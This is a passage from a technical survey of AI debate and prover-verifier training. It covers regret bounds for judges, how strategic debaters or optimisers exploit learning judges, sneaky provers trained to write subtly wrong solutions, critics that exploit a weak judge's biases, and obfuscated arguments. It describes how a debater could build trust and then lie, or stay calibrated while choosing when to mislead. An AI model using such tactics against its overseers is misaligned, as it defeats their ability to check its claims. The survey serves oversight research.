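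Suppose the judge can also believe A but send a randomly chosen tenth of disagreements to an expert, with each check adding a tenth as much loss as a mistake. The series contains 80 disagreements. On the debates as they happened, this option would have needed 8 checks and caught 4 of the 40 lies, for a loss of 36.8, so the judge's ordinary regret is only 3.2. But if A would never risk exposure, it would not have lied. Only B's 40 errors would have caused disagreements, and the loss would have been 0.4 from four checks, so the judge's policy regret is 39.6. Policy regret is larger because it counts the lies the checks would have deterred as well as those they would have caught.

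Arora and colleagues prove that for every player, some adaptive opponent makes the player's policy regret grow in proportion to T, so no player can guarantee low policy regret in general. The opponent finds an option y that the player chooses first with positive probability p. If the player starts with y, every option has a loss of 1 in each later round, and otherwise every option has a loss of 0 throughout. The player's expected loss is about pT, while starting with any other option would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all options have the same loss in each round after the first.

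That proof needs rounds in which every option is wrong, which cannot happen if A and B always give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. A small change to the proof fixes this. Suppose the judge is more likely to believe A than B in the first debate. If it believes A, the debaters toss a coin before each later debate to decide who defends the truth. Otherwise, B always defends the truth. A judge who starts by believing A is then wrong in half of the later debates on average, whatever it does, while a judge who always believed B would make no mistakes after the first debate. Policy regret is therefore at least about a quarter of all debates.

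This scheme requires both debaters to take part, so an honest opponent again helps the judge. If B is right in every debate, whatever the judge has done before, then always believing B leads to no mistakes, whether or not the series is rerun. Policy regret and ordinary regret then both equal the judge's total number of mistakes. Multiplicative weights keeps the expected number of mistakes below 2√(T ln 2), even if A remembers everything and plans for the whole series.

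Arora and colleagues also have a positive result for opponents with limited memory, whose behaviour depends only on the player's last m choices. The player groups the rounds into blocks of length τ, makes one choice per block, and gives its learning algorithm only the average loss in each block. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

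τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term accounts for the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. When R grows like √J, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a judge who uses multiplicative weights on two debaters that react to the last five verdicts, blocks of about 330 debates keep policy regret to at most 46,000 in a million debates, or 4.6 per cent. For 10,000 debates, the upper bound is 22 per cent even with the best block length.

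Few judges would want to keep believing one debater for 330 debates while evidence against it accumulates. The memory limit is also hard to enforce. An organisation can hide old verdicts from the debaters and start a fresh copy of each debater for every debate, but if it trains the debaters on past verdicts, they will still retain information from them.

### What a planner can extract from a learner

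Another line of research studies how much the planner can gain. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a two-player game that an "optimiser" and a learner repeat T times. They compare the optimiser's payoff with the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimiser could get by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get almost that much per round by playing the same strategy every time, provided that none of the learner's options is redundant.

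The optimiser can sometimes get more. Many no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an option whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best option. In the game below, each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, and δ is a tiny bonus.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
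| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner picks Mid and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser announces Bottom at most half the time, it gets at most 0 on average, whether the learner picks Left or Right.

Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser instead plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. After the first half, the learner's totals are slightly above 0 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. Bottom quickly pushes Left's total below 0, so the learner moves to Right. Mid's total now rises by 1 per round, but it starts from −500 and reaches 0 only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly the whole second half, and the optimiser collects about 1,000 in total, an average of 1 per round.

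The learner ends with a total near 0, and no single option would have earned more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But Mid would have earned 1 in each of the roughly 500 rounds when the learner played Right. Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained in hindsight by replacing every use of one option with another, with a separate replacement for each option. Here it is about 500.

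Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from a vanishing term, against a learner with low swap regret. If the learner has no swap regret, then in the rounds where it chose Right, Right was close to its best response to the optimiser's average behaviour in those rounds. The optimiser could have announced that average as its strategy, so it did no better in those rounds than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other option. Hartline explains that the learner keeps separate totals for each option it plays, so when it moves to Right it starts a new set of totals, in which Mid looks better at once.

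Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is a game in which an optimiser gains more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

The protection can take a long time to take effect. In an example of Hartline's, the optimiser gets 1 only when the learner makes a choice that lowers the learner's own payoff by a small amount ε. The Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimiser can still get an average of r/ε per round from a learner whose average swap regret is r. With ε = 0.01, a regret of 0.005 lets the optimiser get half of the maximum. A judge who is nearly indifferent between two options can therefore have very low regret and still give a debater much more than the Stackelberg value.

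### From one opponent to two debaters

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner with only two options, because such a learner also has no swap regret. The result applies to a no-regret judge who can only believe A or believe B, even one who uses multiplicative weights.

This applies to the trust-building example if we treat B's errors as chance events with a fixed rate, which leaves A as the only planner. A could announce that it will lie at random slightly less often than B errs. The judge would still do best to believe A, and nearly as many lies would get through as in the example. Building trust first therefore does not increase the number of successful lies in the long run, but it lets A choose when to tell them, which can matter more than their number.

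The theorem also limits the debater's gain but not the judge's errors. If B is wrong in 40 per cent of debates, A's Stackelberg value already assumes that A lies in almost 40 per cent of them. No learning rule can make the judge accurate, so accuracy has to come from the quality of the opponent.

Judges usually have more than two options, such as sending a dispute to an expert, asking for more evidence or declining to decide. A third option is enough to make mean-based learning exploitable in some games, so a designer who gives the judge such options should also give it an algorithm with low swap regret. Low swap regret may still not be enough when the debaters hold private information or the judge reacts to a sequence of moves, as happens in any real debate. Hartline notes that both kinds of game need stronger conditions.

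Results for two players can also fail when a third is added. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with one optimiser and two no-regret learners in which the optimiser gets strictly less than the Stackelberg value. A debate in which A plans while B and the judge learn has the same structure, so A's guaranteed gain need not carry over. The paper restores a guarantee by using a modified value, which assumes that the learners respond to the optimiser's announced strategy with a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices may depend on a shared signal.

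*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) compares learning algorithms by the set of long-run outcomes an optimiser can choose from when playing against them. All no-regret algorithms have the same worst case, which is the payoff the learner would get against an opponent whose only aim is to hurt it. If two opposed debaters work together against the judge, the judge is right half the time in this worst case, whichever no-regret algorithm it uses.

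Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, give the optimiser a simulator of the learner or a prediction of the payoffs. If the optimiser knows how accurate the simulator is, it needs fewer rounds to find a near-Stackelberg strategy. Without knowing this, it generally cannot secure both near-Stackelberg payoffs when the advice is good and no regret when the advice is bad. The result transfers readily to debate, because a debater could train a model on a judge's published verdicts and rehearse against it. The judge would then have fewer real debates in which to notice that something was wrong.

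### Experts who want the judge to believe them

The optimisers above try to maximise their payoffs in a general game. A separate literature is closer to debate in one respect, because its learner aims only to predict accurately and consults several experts who compete for influence. Each expert reports a probability for a yes-or-no event, and the learner gives more weight to those who have predicted well. The experts may misreport their beliefs to gain weight.

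Whether experts report honestly depends on how the algorithm scores them. Suppose an expert believes that a claim is true with probability 0.7. Under quadratic loss, the squared distance between report and outcome, it minimises its expected loss by reporting 0.7. Under absolute loss, a report of r has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is smallest at r = 1, so the expert exaggerates. Absolute loss is the natural measure for a judge who accepts the claim with probability r, because it equals the judge's probability of being wrong. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, prove that with absolute loss and experts who seek credibility, no algorithm has vanishing regret, even if it randomises, whereas multiplicative weights achieves it when experts are honest.

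*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) achieves both truthful reports and no regret when experts care only about their influence in the next round. For experts who look further ahead, it gives a truthful algorithm whose regret shrinks in experiments, but it does not prove that this always happens. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the approach to a learner who picks several experts at once.

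*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) studies forecasters who plan ahead. Each forecaster wants the algorithm to select it as often as possible, and may misreport today to be selected much later. A standard method, follow-the-regularised-leader, handles this by smoothing the choice of leader so that no single round changes it much. As long as no forecaster uses a strategy that is clearly worse than another, the algorithm's predictions remain competitive with the most accurate beliefs any forecaster holds.

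This result is the closest thing here to a guarantee for a judge facing debaters who plan ahead, but it assumes that the forecasters value being selected for its own sake and do not care which claims the learner ends up believing. Debater A in the trust-building example wants influence only to get the judge to accept 40 falsehoods, and the model does not cover forecasters with that aim.

### When the debaters are the learners

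*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies regret to debate, but the debaters minimise it while the judge stays fixed. Two debaters play the same game T times, and a fixed matrix gives the reward for every pair of arguments. If the game is zero-sum and both debaters have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

The difficulty is that messages of 1,000 bits allow N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments, and ordinary algorithms need at least one step per argument in each round. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play in a single step, as a capable language model might approximately do. An earlier lower bound shows that even with an exact oracle, efficient algorithms can still have regret of order √N. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before it searches, a known algorithm achieves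 regret of order √(T ln N). For a million debates with 1,000-bit messages, this is about 26,000, or 2.6 per cent of the debates, ignoring a constant factor.

Their new algorithm also controls internal regret, which is like swap regret but allows only one option to be replaced with one other in hindsight. It achieves the same order of regret for both kinds, but needs roughly T oracle calls per round.

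The researchers tested whether noise helps the judge, using GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions whose source passages only the debaters could see. The judge gave each side a probability after every round, for up to five rounds. In one condition, the researchers added noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters and some randomness to the debaters' word choice. The judge then picked the correct answer more often than without noise (one-sided p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared three noisy conditions with one control on a small sample, and the model is now several generations old.

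The convergence result requires a judge without memory. If the verdicts change the judge, they also change the matrix, and the debaters' average play no longer has a single equilibrium to approach. Even with a fixed judge, equilibrium play is useful only if it gives the right answer, and Lechner and colleagues point out that this model assumes it does. In their own model, where debaters must discover the judge's rule from its verdicts, they find cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after only a constant number of mistakes.

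### Advisers and a person over many conversations

Work on repeated conversation between people and AI advisers comes closest to a judge who meets the same systems day after day. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a person and a model discuss a prediction each day, taking turns to state their current estimate, and later see the outcome. Both must satisfy "conversation calibration". Roughly, over all days on which one party says 0.7 at a certain point in the conversation just after the other has said 0.4, the event must happen about 70 per cent of the time. Over enough days, the two then come within ε of each other after at most

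K = 1/(ε²δ)

rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, and their final predictions are more accurate than their first ones. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. The condition is much weaker than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and standard algorithms can enforce it for any starting model.

However, calibration constrains only averages, so an adviser who plans ahead can stay calibrated and still choose when to mislead. An adviser who knows the outcomes could forecast a probability of 0.9 on 900 days when the event will happen and on 100 days of its choice when it won't. It would be perfectly calibrated, and the person would be highly confident on the 100 days the adviser had picked to mislead them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that the protocols are for advisers who report what they believe.

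Collina and colleagues replace honest advisers with strategic ones. A user, Alice, has to choose an action whose value depends on an unknown state of the world y. She can talk privately with k AI advisers, each with its own utility function Uᵢ. None of them needs to share her utility u_A, but some weighted average of theirs must come close to it. For weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a constant c,

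|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u_A(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which wants good treatment but also favours one company's drugs. If every company has a model, the biases cancel in the average.

The advisers first commit to rules of conversation, and Alice sees these rules and responds as well as she can. She and the advisers share a correct prior over the possible situations. If a fully aligned adviser could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium among the advisers she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that aligned adviser.

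The proof compares the equilibrium with the case where one adviser switches to the fully informative rule. Alice then learns the best action, and the result is the same whichever adviser switches. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each is at least as well off as it would be if Alice were fully informed. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities is therefore also no lower than if she were fully informed, and that average is within ε of Alice's utility, up to the constant.

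Two variants relax the conditions. In the first, Alice reports her beliefs truthfully and chooses actions with some randomness, favouring better ones. She needs only approximate knowledge of each action's value. In the second, she evaluates every adviser over a trial period and then uses only the best, which removes the assumptions about the distribution of cases.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for ordinary debate. Suppose one debater gets 1 if the judge accepts the claim, the other gets 1 if the judge rejects it, and the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict. Any weighted average of the debaters' utilities depends only on the verdict, while the judge's utility also depends on whether the claim is true, so the two differ by at least 1/2 in some case. With ε = 1/2, the theorem's bound of 2ε on the shortfall is 1, which is the whole scale. The theorem requires each adviser to care somewhat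 about the user's success, and debaters trained only to win don't meet that condition.

Alice also learns nothing from one decision to the next. She knows each adviser's rule in advance, and the rule cannot depend on earlier decisions, so an adviser in this model cannot plan to be honest for 100 debates and then lie. Any extra protection from the trial period depends on the adviser Alice selects continuing to behave as it did while she was testing it.

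## Verifiers trained in alternation with honest and dishonest provers

The judges in the last two sections choose from a fixed list of rules or debaters. A neural network's acceptance rule instead depends on its weights, so each round of training can change how it treats any argument. Several groups have trained neural network verifiers in alternation with provers. The prover looks for false arguments that the current verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on those arguments.

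### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the basic game. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question that it cannot solve alone. A prover sees the question and sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability p that the answer is yes. There is no refuter. Each side minimises its average loss:

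- the verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer;
- the prover's loss is −log p, whatever the correct answer is.

The two sides therefore have the same interest when the answer is yes and opposite interests when it is no.

Whether the equilibrium verifier is correct depends on who commits first. In a small example adapted from one by Anil and colleagues, the prover draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black, always claims that it is red, and can either show it or keep it hidden.

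If the verifier commits first, it can announce that it will accept a card only if it can see that the card is red. The prover's best reply is to show every red card, and it cannot get a black card accepted, so every verdict is correct.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is never to show a card. The verifier has no information and gives p = 1/2, so the prover's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the prover committed to showing its red cards instead, the verifier would infer that hidden cards are black. With p = 0.99 for a red card and p = 0.01 for a hidden one, the prover's average loss would be about 2.3. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true. The failure depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss, which heavily penalises a confident rejection. A prover that maximised the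 average of p would get 1/2 from either plan.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover never shows a card. The prover gains nothing by showing a card that will be ignored, and the verifier gains nothing by using messages that never show one.

The verifier must also commit before it learns which question it will face. Otherwise its best rule is a constant one that gives the right answer to that question without reading the message. Together, these choices allow eight versions of the game:

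| Order of commitment | Versions | Is the equilibrium verifier correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before the question is known | 2 | Always |
| Both at once, before the question is known | 1 | Sometimes |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the question | 1 | Not in general, because the prover reveals nothing |
| Question known before the verifier commits | 4 | Not in general, because the verifier can ignore the prover |

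For the first row, Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that a perfect deterministic verifier is among those available. (Prover-estimator debate has a prover-led equilibrium, but its judge is fixed and has no rule to choose.)

The verifier-led equilibrium is hard to compute, so Anil and colleagues aimed for a simultaneous one and then checked whether the verifier was sound. This works in the card game. They prove that gradient descent reaches the good protocol from any starting point where the prover sends every permitted message with positive probability, because the verifier can learn what a red card means even if the prover sends one only occasionally.

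Their second task used images of 10 by 10 squares, each containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to point to the right place. Accuracy during training is a poor test, since the verifier might be recognising a "tell", a habit the prover happens to show when making false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover, or optimised the messages directly. The frozen verifier accepted almost no false claims, while a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

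The theorem holds for any prover in the game, but the experiment tested only the attacks that the optimisers found. Until the verifier is frozen, nothing in the method prevents a training update from reopening a flaw.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and the verifier scored them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. One prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. In the "helpful" role, training rewarded correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, incorrect ones. Each round had three steps:

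1. The verifier started from its initial weights and trained on correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover started from its own initial weights and trained by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which stayed fixed.
3. The prover's new solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the mix of solutions carried over between rounds, so it was the verifier's entire state. The verifier was the leader because it stayed fixed while the prover adapted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-led equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness if the prover can be any deterministic function. Real language models don't meet this condition, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

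The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds of training, as examples from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) show. One problem gives Aliya's age as 3, says that Shawna is three times as old, and asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and wrote 36. In round 3, it made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 years old and her father 75, so all the arithmetic was right and the mistake was in reading the problem.

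The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive it and counted the training steps they needed, which generally rose over five rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, while smaller verifiers remained vulnerable until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes.

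The aim was to produce solutions that people could check. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions by a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds and finally matched their accuracy on the initial model's solutions. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

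Kim and Lee suggest that much of this loss is avoidable. They first train a solver for correctness and then a separate "translator" that rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them. In their small replication, the solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, the translator got 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained with roughly the method of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

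The human checkers also had memories. In the main study, each contractor worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue, and never found out which judgements were correct. In an earlier pilot, ten people saw the sneaky solutions in order of training round over a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, possibly because the lies had improved, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

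Their evidence for soundness therefore covers more than the current prover, but not every prover. They tested three kinds of attack and acknowledge that there is no simple way to test all sneaky provers in the model family.

### How a closed flaw can reopen

A verifier that trains only against the latest prover can get stuck in a cycle in which each version is sound against the prover it trained on but can be fooled by the next one. Suppose the verifier has room to learn just one check, either of the arithmetic or of how the solution reads the problem. If it checks the arithmetic, the prover misreads the problem. The verifier then learns to check the reading and loses its check on arithmetic, so the prover goes back to making arithmetic errors.

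Replay adds old lies to the new training data, so training favors keeping both checks if the verifier has the capacity for them. If the verifier fits every stored example perfectly, no stored lie can succeed again. If its possible rules are also finite in number and include the correct one, the mistake bounds for arbitrary sequences limit how many new lies can succeed. However, neural networks fit their data only approximately, and a new lie may differ from every stored one.

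Replay does not make up for a lack of capacity. A verifier that can learn only one check will learn the one that catches the more common lie in the archive, and the prover will tell the other lie. The verifier then fails every time, for the same reason as the judge who follows the debater with the better record.

Experiments on other adversarial tasks show both the forgetting and the benefit of replay. In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024), detectors of tampered data trained against a series of attackers and forgot earlier ones. A detector trained against all the attackers together did better than the others, even on the first attack, in which one of the others had specialised. However, the attacks varied little, so much of the test data had already appeared in training. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) also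 finds that a model forgets more as attacks accumulate. Its remedy is a limited store of old examples, both typical ones and ones near the boundary between classes.

*DACE* (2026), which trains a language model to resist harmful requests, chooses which old attacks to replay by estimating how dangerous each one still is. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times in replay, the estimate is

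(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

An attack that has failed eight times out of eight gets an estimate of 0.1. The method also gradually discounts old results, because the defender keeps changing. If the eight failures together count as only one, the estimate rises to 1/3, and the attack is more likely to return to training. A fixed archive would not distinguish between an attack that the defender resisted recently and one that it last faced many rounds ago.

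Old lies can also lose their influence as the archive grows. Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round an equal share of a fixed amount of verifier data, so each share shrinks as rounds are added. Kim and Lee weight round i in proportion to 2ⁱ, so by round 5 the solutions from round 0 make up only 1/63 of the mixture, or 1.6 per cent, instead of 16.7 per cent with equal weights. A verifier trained this way adapts faster to new lies but can more easily forget the first ones. In the two rounds Kim and Lee report, the sneaky translator needed more steps the second time, but two rounds are too few to show whether early flaws come back.

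Even with replay, retraining can leave a verifier easier to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tried a second reward that gave a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness did not match the prover's role. With this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number rose again only from round 5. They suspect that the two provers had developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the error. In support of this, a very small model could still tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout this training, whereas with the main reward it could barely do so by the last round. The result doesn't show that an earlier flaw reopened.

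A verifier may also be fooled by new lies of a familiar kind. The Go program KataGo had a weakness involving groups of stones that form a ring, and its developers trained it on attacks that exploited the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still beat one retrained version in 65 per cent of games and another, which searched much longer before each move, in 56 per cent. The attacks used different shapes inside the ring, which a human player could easily handle. Replay protects a verifier against the examples in the archive, but may not protect it against much else.

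### Optimising for the worst case

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game to longer conversations and changes what the players optimise. Training usually minimises average error, which can favour an unsound verifier. Suppose one verifier has a 10 per cent chance of error on every question, while another always accepts the false claims that make up 1 per cent of the questions and is right about the rest. The second has the lower average error, but a prover who can choose the claim will fool it every time. The first is a valid proof system because repetition can reduce its errors.

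Anil and colleagues avoid this trade-off by assuming that a perfect verifier is available. Hammond and Adam-Day show that once they relax the restrictions of that model, a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They restore the connection by using worst-case errors. Let E₁ be the highest probability of error on any true claim and E₀ the highest on any false claim. The verifier minimises E₁ + E₀, and the prover minimises E₁ − E₀. They prove that the approximate verifier-led equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proof systems (Theorem 8).

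Training for such an equilibrium is difficult. The worst question may not be in the training data, so Hammond and Adam-Day propose a third player that searches for it. The prover should also learn much faster than the verifier, so that the verifier always faces something close to the prover's best reply. (For the card game, Anil and colleagues did the opposite and updated the verifier five times for each update of the prover.)

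They compare these protocols, along with versions that limit what the verifier learns beyond the answer:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One message, then a verdict | MA, a randomised version of NP |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many messages | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many messages, with questions from the verifier | PSPACE |
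| mnip | Two, cooperating but unable to communicate | Many messages, with questions from the verifier | NEXP |

The class PSPACE describes which problems suitable verifiers could settle, while Theorem 8 describes what an equilibrium would be like. Neither result implies that training will reach an equilibrium. A network can reach a point where small changes no longer improve it and still be wrong about many questions, without contradicting the PSPACE result. Training could also converge perfectly on a problem that is easy to solve without a prover.

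In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs are the same apart from the labels of their points. With nip, it learned to answer almost perfectly, while the other protocols gave no improvement. The task favours nip because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which it can't do when the prover sends only one message.

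The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both from scratch on successful conversations from all earlier rounds, a full form of replay. All protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip had the largest gain in accuracy, about 11 per cent. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number considerably, and mnip reduced it most.

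These tests measure the verifier against the provers from its own training, which included neither the third player nor the worst-case objective. Theorem 8 therefore does not guarantee that the trained verifiers are sound against arbitrary provers. Replay from earlier rounds lowers the risk that a fixed flaw returns but does not eliminate it.

### Training a debate judge with its debaters

The code experiment included a debate protocol, in which the judge trained alongside both debaters. The judge accepted too few programs at the start, and training made this worse because the judge learned only from conversations in which its verdict was right. A judge that rejects nearly every program is right mainly when it rejects, so most of its training examples are rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verdicts in the training data with the true labels. Every protocol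 then had fewer cases in which the verifier always failed, and debate did particularly well.

Few later experiments appear to retrain a debate judge repeatedly against debaters who adapt to it. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, trains both the debater and the judge, but without this loop. A separate model first picks out the debates most likely to mislead it, and the debater trains on those. The researchers then split the training videos in half, and a debater trained on each half argues about the other. The judge therefore trains on arguments about videos that the debater has not memorised. The judge also sees debates written by a teacher model and a quarter of the videos without any debate.

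This prepares the judge for the arguments it will meet in use. But the debater never learns how the trained judge decides, so the procedure supports soundness only against debaters without that knowledge, and not against one that keeps training against the finished judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) takes the opposite approach and freezes the judge. A generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge, a weaker model, decides. Without the critic, the generator learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

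A frozen judge cannot regain an old flaw, but it also cannot correct the flaws it has. In early runs, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which stopped the exploitation but did not remove the preference. They report that in concurrent work by Wells and others, also with a weaker judge, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes such exploitation as an open challenge.

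Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than updating the judge during training, because the critic's ability grows along with the generator's. However, retraining the judge whenever debaters find a flaw can remove the flaw, so that the critic doesn't have to expose it each time. Retraining also risks forgetting, and there is a further risk if one model plays both roles. *V₁* (2026), which trains a model both to write programs and to judge them, warns that the model may start to write empty programs, because they are easy to judge correctly and so earn the verifier a high reward. In a debate, separate rewards for the judge and the debaters would remove that incentive.

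Retraining, like any learning from corrected verdicts, also needs correct labels. Kirchner and colleagues and Hammond and Adam-Day had these labels for every training problem, while Kenton and colleagues deliberately did not use them in their main debate training. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained on problems with known answers might also work in areas where answers are not known, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

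## Prover-estimator debate, where a debater learns and the judge stays fixed

Prover-estimator debate keeps the judge fixed and replaces the refuter with an estimator. The estimator's job is easier because it only has to say how likely each step of an argument is to be true, rather than find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. This section describes the July 2026 revision, which corrected the paper's definition of stability.

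### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The protocol responds to what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called the obfuscated arguments problem. In this problem, a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the prover claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The prover divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, and the refuter has to guess which. The prover then divides the chosen interval into ten again, and so on. After about 300 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides x. The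 chance that the refuter has found the factor is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

In the earlier debate about the number of primes below 2ⁿ, Bob could always point to the wrong half because the 2018 theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. A refuter with realistic power can only say there is a flaw somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a refutation, since a dishonest refuter could say the same about any long, correct argument.

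Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the prover write out the whole computation in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this may require far too many steps, because a model may have learned shortcuts whose human-checkable versions are much longer. If a computation has 10,000 steps and each expands into 10,000 smaller ones, the full version has 100 million steps. A debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 20,000, but the refuter must then know which step to dispute.

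The post suggests that the refuter could challenge the prover with similar problems that the refuter has built around a known solution. For example, it could multiply two primes it chose and ask the prover for a factor. A prover that fails probably had no grounds for its claims about x either. This approach works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### One debate, step by step

In each of the protocol's d rounds, the prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule M, such as "all the subclaims are true", determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.

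1. The prover answers the original question yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes, and the protocol draws yes or no with that probability. The prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and then lists the q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability in turn, taking into account the draws so far. After each one, the protocol draws true or false with that probability.
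4. The protocol applies M to the draws and compares the outcome, 1 or 0, with the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim. The prover wins the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks one subclaim as the next current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the human oracle answers the remaining subclaim, and the prover wins or loses the difference between that answer and the estimator's probability.

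The game is zero-sum, and its stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, up to 1 for the human oracle's answer.

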